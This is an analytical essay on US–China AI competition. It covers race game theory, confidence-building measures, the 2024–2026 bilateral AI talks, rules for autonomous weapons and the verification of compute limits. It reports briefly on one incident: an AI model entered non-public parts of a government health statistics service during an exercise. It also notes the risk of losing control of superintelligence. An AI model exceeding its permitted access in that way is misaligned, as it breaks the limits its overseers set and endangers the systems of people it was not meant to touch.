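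Groups with quite different priorities name the same danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt dangerous AI development, and they list geopolitical instability and misuse beside the risk of extinction. Frelinger and Mueller don't want to restrict the pace of AI, but their plan also aims to avoid strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, looked for something the opposing camps could build on. They concluded that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own lives, and that nobody can build the institutions for that without enough stability between competing states.

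Someone who was nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone might doubt this goal, because a war over Taiwan would probably stop most production of advanced chips and they might welcome the delay. But war would be a bad way to seek that delay. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, expect an outright conflict between the United States and China to speed up AI development and to put an agreement between the two countries out of reach. A war could easily reduce the supply of chips and still make AI development more hasty.

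Better relations could also have mixed effects. If they led the United States to sell more of its best chips to China, Chinese AI would advance faster, and people would again argue about whether faster progress is good.

### How tension makes other dangers worse

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Clare, 2022) describes three ways great power conflict could lead to catastrophe. A war could cause one directly or in combination with some other danger. Tension could also do harm without a war, by blocking cooperation against other risks and encouraging dangerous competition. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, calls great power conflict a risk factor for much the same reasons.

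Rendall and colleagues explain how competition between great powers makes AI more dangerous. AGI is quicker and easier to develop without worrying about safety, so a government that cares above all about coming first will be tempted to take time and money away from safety research. It will be reluctant to work on safety with its rival, although both would gain. It will also keep more of its work secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a mistake or argue about the risks.

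When several developers could each release a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, with several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

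Some evidence suggests that rivalry already affects policy. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that rules would help competitors get ahead. Some of them would no doubt oppose the rules anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of China adds to their opposition.

A bigger weakness in the argument is that companies also race one another. In 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Google would have been competing with OpenAI even if the US and China had been on good terms. Lower tension would remove only one cause of haste, though it would also weaken a popular argument against regulating the companies. Cooperation between governments might make several dangerous technologies safer at once, but 80,000 Hours calls this the "best case".

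### A model of the race

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would race even though both would gain from restraint. In their model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful approach and a faster one that neglects safety. One country reaches AGI first and receives a benefit, *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*.

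If both countries race or both are careful, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the careful country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

A country that expects its rival to be careful can raise its own chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by racing. It does so if the extra chance is worth more than the danger:

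(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The extra chance is then worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. The average payoffs depend on whether the danger is smaller or larger than that:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 74 for the racer, 26 for the other | 54 for the racer, 6 for the other |
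| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 74 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 26 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, though both would get 60 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate but both would be better off if they cooperated.

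When *c* is 30, a country prefers to be careful if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 60 is more than 54. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, since 30 is more than 6. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last, depending on what each country expects of the other.

In this model, a country whose rival is racing always does better by racing too, however large *c* is, because the rival has already put both of them in danger. Making two governments afraid of AI is therefore not enough to stop them from racing. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because defeat and the loss of sovereignty seem worse. Under the model's assumptions, this is true of countries that distrust each other, but not necessarily of all countries.

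The model has no separate variable for hostility, but hostility probably lowers *B*, because coming second to an enemy is much worse than coming second to a friendly country. If better relations raised *B* from 20 to 70, the extra chance of winning would be worth only 0.3 × 30, or 9, so a danger of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. If leaders instead expected the winner to conquer the loser, *B* might be −100, although Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive. The extra chance would then be worth 60, and a danger of 30 would no longer make restraint stable.

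The model also implies that removing the danger of war can encourage countries to race, because that danger is part of *c*. Suppose it accounts for 10 of the 30 units. Without it, *c* is 20, which is less than 24, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Both countries then race and get 40 each, when they could have had 60. A measure that makes rivalry safer without making the rivals friendlier might therefore encourage them to compete harder. Nobody knows whether the effect would be large enough to matter, but it is one reason to value lower tension as well as fewer ways for a war to start.

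Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, that no other countries are involved, and that companies do as their governments decide. The first assumption may be the most doubtful. If China cares more about putting AI to use than about having the best model, it sees a smaller gap between first and second place than the United States does.

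### What repetition changes

Governments can revise their AI policy every year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, each country can threaten to race in every later round if the other ever races. The threat wouldn't work if both sides knew which round would be the last. Neither would hold back in that round, so neither would gain by holding back in the one before, and so on back to the first.

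Let *p* be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. While they wait, the countries earn something from less advanced AI. Each gets *C* if both are careful and *D* if both race, while a country that races alone gets *F*. With the threat in place, restraint lasts if:

*c* + (*p* / (1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the truce, because a long race is more dangerous and brings lower returns. The right side is what it gains, which is a better chance of reaching AGI in that round and briefly higher earnings.

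This example keeps *c* at 10, where a single choice leads both countries to race, and sets *C* to 5, *D* to 4 and *F* to 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.2, so restraint lasts. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side falls to 11 and the right side rises to 13, so each country does better by breaking the truce. The chance stays fixed within each version of the game, so this compares two different races. Still, it suggests that countries could hold back while AGI seems distant but break the truce as it gets close, when restraint matters most.

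The threat also fails if neither side can tell whether the other is racing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even governments that agree about the danger will need a way to check on each other.

Root's 2026 RAND study reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. The two countries settle into mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth. They become more competitive when they play repeatedly and when breakthroughs in AGI bring "wonder weapons".

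The two RAND studies thus reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, probably because they give the players different options. Abraham and colleagues let a country change only its own speed. Neither study tests which game the United States and China are playing.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues call their argument against racing the "triple risk". A country that races for superintelligence may lose to its rival, provoke a war or build something that nobody can control. Older arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new, because a country could win the race and still lose everything. This third risk also broadens the argument's appeal, since even a leader who cares only about national power has reason to fear all three.

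Katzke and Futerman (2024) had made a similar argument, starting from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race makes both war and loss of control more likely. They say it also endangers liberal democracy, because whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to cooperate if it could rely on the other to do the same.

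*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how large the risk of losing control must be for this to hold. Here restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and both sides get 0. Let *W* be the value of winning with AI under control, *D* the harm if the winner loses control of it, and *q* the chance of that happening. Building it while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative if:

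*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a risk above 10 per cent is enough to make restraint stable. At twenty times as bad, a 5 per cent risk is enough.

The harm of losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula. It matters a great deal in RAND's model because somebody always reaches AGI there, so a careful country still has to worry about coming second.

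But a country that suspects its rival of cheating has reason to fear losing again. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −20 and neither side building 0. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if either or both sides build, and that each has an even chance of winning if both do. A country should then hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is secretly building below 55 per cent. If losing is worth −10 instead, it should hold back only if that chance is below about 18 per cent. Tension makes defeat look worse and cheating look more likely, and both make countries less willing to hold back.

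Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made a well-known case for an American lead, thinks governments can't trust each other enough to keep an agreement. Governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind forever. He expects the temptation to break an agreement to be too strong in a close race. The mathematics can't prove him wrong, but it does show that his conclusion depends on how much the two governments distrust each other, which can change.

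### How many specialists agree?

No public survey shows how widely people in AI governance support this goal. The best attempt is probably a survey from October and November 2022, for which Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it had reason to think knew the field. The 107 who replied said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. They also described their main plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, estimated the risk of catastrophe, and gave a date by which they expected such AI.

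Rethink Priorities shares its survey results only with people who request them and accept its rules on sharing, so they offer no public evidence about how any one goal fared. A member of the Rethink Priorities team has pointed out that the survey took place before ChatGPT and that some of its omissions may now look odd. The invitations went to people who knew about AI governance from the standpoint of the very long-run future, so the replies wouldn't represent diplomats or generals.

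In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses to its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* from its members and partner institutes. Of those who said where they lived, 84 per cent were in North America. The Council asked for forecasts, not priorities. Respondents thought putting AI into military systems would make great power conflict more likely, and 53 per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment AI governance.

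Respondents most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely source of binding international rules, so by their account a conflict between the two would make such rules less likely. That supports the risk-factor argument as a forecast, but it doesn't show how many respondents would put preventing conflict ahead of other goals, such as better testing of AI models.

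Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found less agreement about how AI would reshape conflict. Of their respondents, 32 per cent were unsure, 23 per cent expected new great power conflict, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional conflicts and 15 per cent expected no significant change. One respondent thought the rivalry between the United States and China might matter less than which AI models other countries come to depend on.

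The case for broad support therefore rests mostly on what individuals and organisations have written. Pruet and colleagues, for example, want an international order that makes conflict between peer competitors less likely and relies less on luck. Such a sentence is easy to write, and a company that sells AI to governments has good reason to write it. Pruet and colleagues also admit that none of the senior security figures they interviewed felt confident that they knew the best course of action.

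### The same end by opposite means

Some hope to keep the peace through American strength. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a comfortable lead in AI, then give up part of it to work on safety. The lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of power. Others favor restraint. Mazarr wants the United States and China to reassure each other and become less vulnerable, while Scher and colleagues want them to stop the most dangerous AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues fall between these camps because they want restraint but would enforce it by threatening sabotage.

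These people agree that war would be terrible, but each camp thinks the other's policy could cause one. Aschenbrenner thinks a wide American lead makes a challenge hopeless. Someone who follows Fearon's reasoning about declining powers would think the same lead gives China a reason to attack before it falls further behind. Restraint, by contrast, reassures a fearful rival but may tempt an ambitious one. Anyone choosing a policy therefore still faces uncertainty about whether it will help or harm, which the goal seemed to avoid.

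The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how Chinese leaders see the race, and partly about how much danger is worth accepting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name one. Two people who both want peace and believe the same things about China can therefore disagree about whether to support a race, if one would accept a 5 per cent risk and the other no more than 1 per cent.

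Of the 56 specialists who gave both an estimate and a limit on the risk they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at or above their limit. But these 56 are only half of the sample, and those who felt able to give both numbers may differ from those who didn't.

People who disagree about AI can agree more easily on small steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which summarises the same survey, reports on separate questions put to 42 specialists in nuclear and similar weapons. Of these specialists, 72 per cent wanted confidence-building measures on AI, such as sharing information about its use in nuclear command. Such measures can be acceptable both to supporters of American strength, because they require no concessions, and to supporters of restraint, as a start.

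### Is peace worth any price?

Some people reject the goal, or at least the version that puts avoiding war above everything else. If superintelligence let one government watch and manipulate everyone, its rule might never end. A democracy that would do anything to avoid war might let a dictatorship gain that power. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expressed the same fear about communism.

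The bargaining model gives this objection some support. The less willing a state is to fight, the worse the deal it will accept. If everyone knows that a state will never fight, its rival can demand everything. Accepting any terms to keep the peace could therefore lead to the domination that the critics fear.

Rendall and colleagues accept that fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but they doubt that racing to build superintelligence is the way to prevent it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States. Racing also requires China to stand by while the United States builds the system, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated with tolerable losses. If the winner couldn't control the system, winning wouldn't protect anyone's freedom.

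War can entrench tyranny too, because governments take emergency powers to fight and the victor may be a dictatorship. Most people who want to reduce the risk of war aren't proposing surrender. CFR's questionnaire, for example, defines stability as a low likelihood of great power conflict, crisis and disruption, and says that this doesn't mean preserving any particular international order.

Still, the objection is persuasive for people who care most about the very long-run future. Clare estimates a 45 per cent chance of a major great power war by 2100, and a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that this century will see such a war and that it will do lasting damage. Together, these estimates imply that between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 23 major wars would do lasting damage. A concession that cut the chance of war by ten percentage points would then cut the chance of lasting damage by roughly 0.01 to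 0.4 percentage points.

If the same concession raised the chance of permanent worldwide tyranny by a full percentage point, it would be a bad trade by that measure, even though it might save millions of lives. The estimates are rough and may omit much of the harm that tension causes without a war. Still, based on these estimates, the goal seems robust only when it means making war less likely on terms both sides can accept. A hotline easily meets that condition because it can prevent an accidental war without giving either side more power over the other.

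## What can rival governments agree on?

Confidence-building measures are modest, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other. The best-known is a hotline. Rivals can also give notice of missile tests, invite foreign officers to watch exercises, or agree how warships should behave when they meet. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) distinguishes these measures from arms control because they don't limit either side's weapons and usually have no inspections or penalties. They are easier to agree on than a treaty, but they don't solve commitment problems.

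A message between rivals helps only if it tells the recipient something. Suppose an AI system from an American company breaks into the computers that run a Chinese power grid, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, since a warning gives the victim time to shut the intruder out. If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls from 50 to 20 per cent:

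(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If Washington would send the same message in either case, the warning would change nothing.

By the same reasoning, if Beijing expects to hear about accidents and no warning arrives, the chance of an attack rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A channel that Beijing wrongly believes to be reliable could therefore make a crisis worse, for instance if American officials didn't think an accident was serious enough to report.

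### The Cold War record

In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline used teleprinters because written messages leave less room for mistranslation than phone calls and give leaders time to think.

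The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test in June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about twenty messages during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the planes leaving an American aircraft carrier were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. They might also have guessed the planes' purpose correctly, so even this case doesn't prove that the hotline prevented anything.

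Leaders can also use a hotline to threaten or lie. Two days after the attack on the *Liberty*, Moscow used the line to warn that it might take military action if Israel kept advancing. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, but Carter didn't believe him.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has a better record. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed one another by steering onto collision courses, aiming guns or flying low over the other side's ships. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal what they were about to do and stop simulating attacks. It didn't limit either navy's size or where its ships could sail. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

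In a 1985 study of the agreement, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reported that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations could explain some of the early improvement, but relations were very poor by the early 1980s. The agreement probably lasted because both navies wanted it. A collision could kill sailors on either side, and neither navy gave up anything it valued by avoiding one.

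It had gaps, though. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and a rule about safe distances couldn't settle that.

The Soviet record may be a poor guide to China, which has been less willing to use such arrangements. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China had also cancelled several military talks the previous August, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Chinese officials often argue that American ships and aircraft should prevent incidents by staying away from China's coast. On this view, rules for close encounters make it safer for the Americans to keep coming. A channel for AI incidents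 would face the same problem if Beijing thought that American uncertainty benefited China.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Commentators agree that the two governments sent the wrong people but disagree about what made them unsuitable. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that both sides sent generalists, none of them from an institution that could both test advanced AI models and decide what to do about the results.

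The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks. Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each country wanted to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever the other did, so they negotiated over when and how to say so.

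A pledge of this kind needs no enforcement, since neither side has a reason to break it. For the same reason, this one probably changed little. It also left "human control" undefined, so a leader who acted on a machine's false warning would still be keeping the pledge.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

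Unofficial contacts continued. In a track two dialogue, people who don't represent their governments, often scholars and former officials, discuss ideas that officials couldn't raise without seeming to commit themselves. The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao is deputy director have held one on AI and security since 2019. Scientists have a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At its meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Western and Chinese researchers agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

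It is hard to show that such talks change policy, because governments rarely disclose where they got an idea. The clearest advantage of these talks is that they can continue when official talks stop, so people in both countries still know whom to call and roughly what the other side means by its terms.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

A new AI model helped bring the governments back to talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Both governments had reason to fear what criminals or terrorists might do with such a model.

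Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from groups outside any government's control. But Asia Society points out that Washington issued no matching statement, and the two sides gave few details of who would meet or what they would discuss.

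Trade negotiators took over the AI talks. Researchers at Fudan University saw an advantage in this because the trade teams already met often through a fairly stable channel. They also expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, would keep export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, because each could turn a discussion of shared dangers into a bargain over commercial advantage.

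Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first discussion of AI in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

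China announced the talks as an AI dialogue, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced a channel for "SI incidents". The difference may be cosmetic, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. But read literally, the American wording might exclude a fault in an ordinary targeting program, which could still start a crisis.

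### What would trigger an alert?

Public statements omit most of the details needed to make the channel work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the recipient should do next. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

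A recent incident shows how hard the threshold is to set. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Had the service been Chinese, an American official might have called this a minor fault and a Chinese official a foreign intrusion into a government network.

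A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce so many alerts that officials might stop reading them closely. A high one would leave out incidents that look harmless to the country responsible but alarming to the country affected. Basing the threshold on what the other side can see might help, so that a government reports any incident that affected the other country's systems, however small the damage. AI companies would also need to tell their government about such incidents, since they are likely to know first.

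Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, predicted that the November round of US–China AI talks would deal with specifics because time had been short in September. It suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

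Bessent shared only some of these priorities. He too wanted a prompt alert system, but he also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. The date was also unclear. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a journalist asked in October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman suggested asking the department responsible.

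### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest account of his remarks.

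The Chinese account is vaguer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. They also report an agreement to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and mention no pledge about military operations. Xi may well have agreed to one, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described.

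Bessent's own description is also vague. He said once that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and another time that no major operation should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because a general could approve an operation and then let drones choose every target in it, and a clash between two navies' drones might not count as a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

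It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. Before the summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described a dialogue in Shenzhen where the governments would share testing methods and create the alert channel. Two days before Trump and Xi met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

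By early December there was no public evidence that a separate meeting had taken place or that the incident channel was working. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they had promised. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the G20 summit of large economies.

### Who should talk, and about what?

Even if both leaders want results, their governments may lack officials with both the expertise and the authority to deliver them, a problem Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models. But AI companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director after four days. More powerful agencies,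 such as the National Security Agency, mostly deal with spying and cyberattacks and know less about how AI models behave. China has a similar problem. Responsibility is spread across several ministries, the police, the security services and the armed forces, and no agency is clearly in charge of assessing the most advanced models.

This helps explain why the Geneva talks produced no results. Diplomats can agree that both sides should report dangerous models, but reporting one requires people who can recognise it and people with the authority to tell a foreign government about it. Asia Society expects it to take at least one to two years to build an arrangement that combines technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures.

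Opinions differ about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues like AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for now. They want American and Chinese experts to compare how they test models and fix problems, without either side making concessions. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful for its own protection, whether or not the other did the same.

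The modest version has a good chance of surviving because it is worthwhile even if neither government trusts the other. But it mainly covers dangers that both countries would try to reduce anyway. It offers little help with the race itself, where each side would hold back only if it knew the other was doing the same.

A good first topic for the United States and China might be the use of AI to make nuclear or biological weapons. Asia Society suggests that neither country wants other states or terrorists to gain this ability. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such dangers in classified conditions since 2024, so the United States has expertise to bring to the discussion. Cyberattacks are more urgent but much more awkward to discuss, because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and copying its AI models.

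The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua scholar who proposes that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI accidents. Officials who rehearsed a response to a runaway cyber tool together would soon find out whether they agreed on what to report and whether calls between them were answered.

### Would China keep its side?

Some Americans object that China would benefit from these agreements without fully honouring them. Journalists, courts and employees can expose an American company that breaks a promise, but those in China have far less freedom to do so. The same agreement might therefore restrain the United States more than China. Exchanges about safety could also teach Chinese developers how to improve their models, or give Beijing an argument for easing export controls.

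A 2015 agreement on hacking gives this objection some support. Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would carry out or support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The security company FireEye reported the following year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

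In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think talks are useful even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, argues that meetings let the United States see where Chinese AI is going and where it is struggling.

The reply is persuasive about talks but much less persuasive about promises. It is also awkward to make in public, because Chu added that talks help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and even how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send a delegate who knew very little. China can also learn from the meetings, and American companies have more to reveal if their models are ahead.

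The objection is strongest against agreements that would leave one side exposed if the other cheated. If the United States stopped training its largest models and China secretly continued, the United States could fall behind. But if China failed to report an accident, the United States would be roughly where it was before the channel existed, unless it had started to take China's silence as evidence that no accident had happened. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, agrees that such controls don't rule out cooperation with China on AI safety. Washington combined the two in November, when the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips a few days before the Shenzhen meeting.

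### Rules for autonomous weapons

Other countries have their own reasons to want limits on military AI, and most of their negotiations take place at the United Nations. China prefers that forum for AI governance more generally. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who described the UN as the main channel, with US-China talks alongside it.

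On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that this followed 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

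Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Countries that want stronger rules could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did to get their 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without those three would do little to prevent a great power war, though it might limit the weapons used in smaller wars that could draw the great powers in.

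The same forum has had one encouraging success, a binding 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which all three great powers later accepted. But blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that no army depended on. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and many armies have concluded from the war in Ukraine that they need it.

The definitions in an agreement may matter as much as its legal force. China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but has described the unacceptable ones so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons and leave armies free to build nearly everything they wanted. To be banned under its proposals, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected.

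A non-binding text could still help if it defined human control precisely. The United States and China could then use the definition in their own pledge, and other countries could ask them whether a particular weapon met that definition.

### Why AI limits are harder to check than missile limits

The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Each country could watch the other's missile silos from space and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Russia stopped cooperating before the treaty ended, but inspections worked well while they continued, partly because silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use.

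Inspectors have also handled harder cases. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made a missile banned by a 1987 treaty and still made a permitted one that looked similar from the outside. American inspectors stayed at the factory gate for 13 years, measuring what came out and using an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without studying the whole design.

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines why rival governments can agree to limit some technologies but not others. It identifies two features that matter. If inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses, they have to look very closely. If the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces, looking closely reveals many unrelated secrets. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose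 too much.

AI does badly on both counts. The same model can write business software or plan a cyberattack, and the same data centre can serve hospitals and an army. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval in minutes.

For this reason, most proposals for checking limits on AI development concentrate on chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations without inspection, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size would take:

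10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years. A country that wanted to cheat would therefore need a very large data centre, which would be hard to hide.

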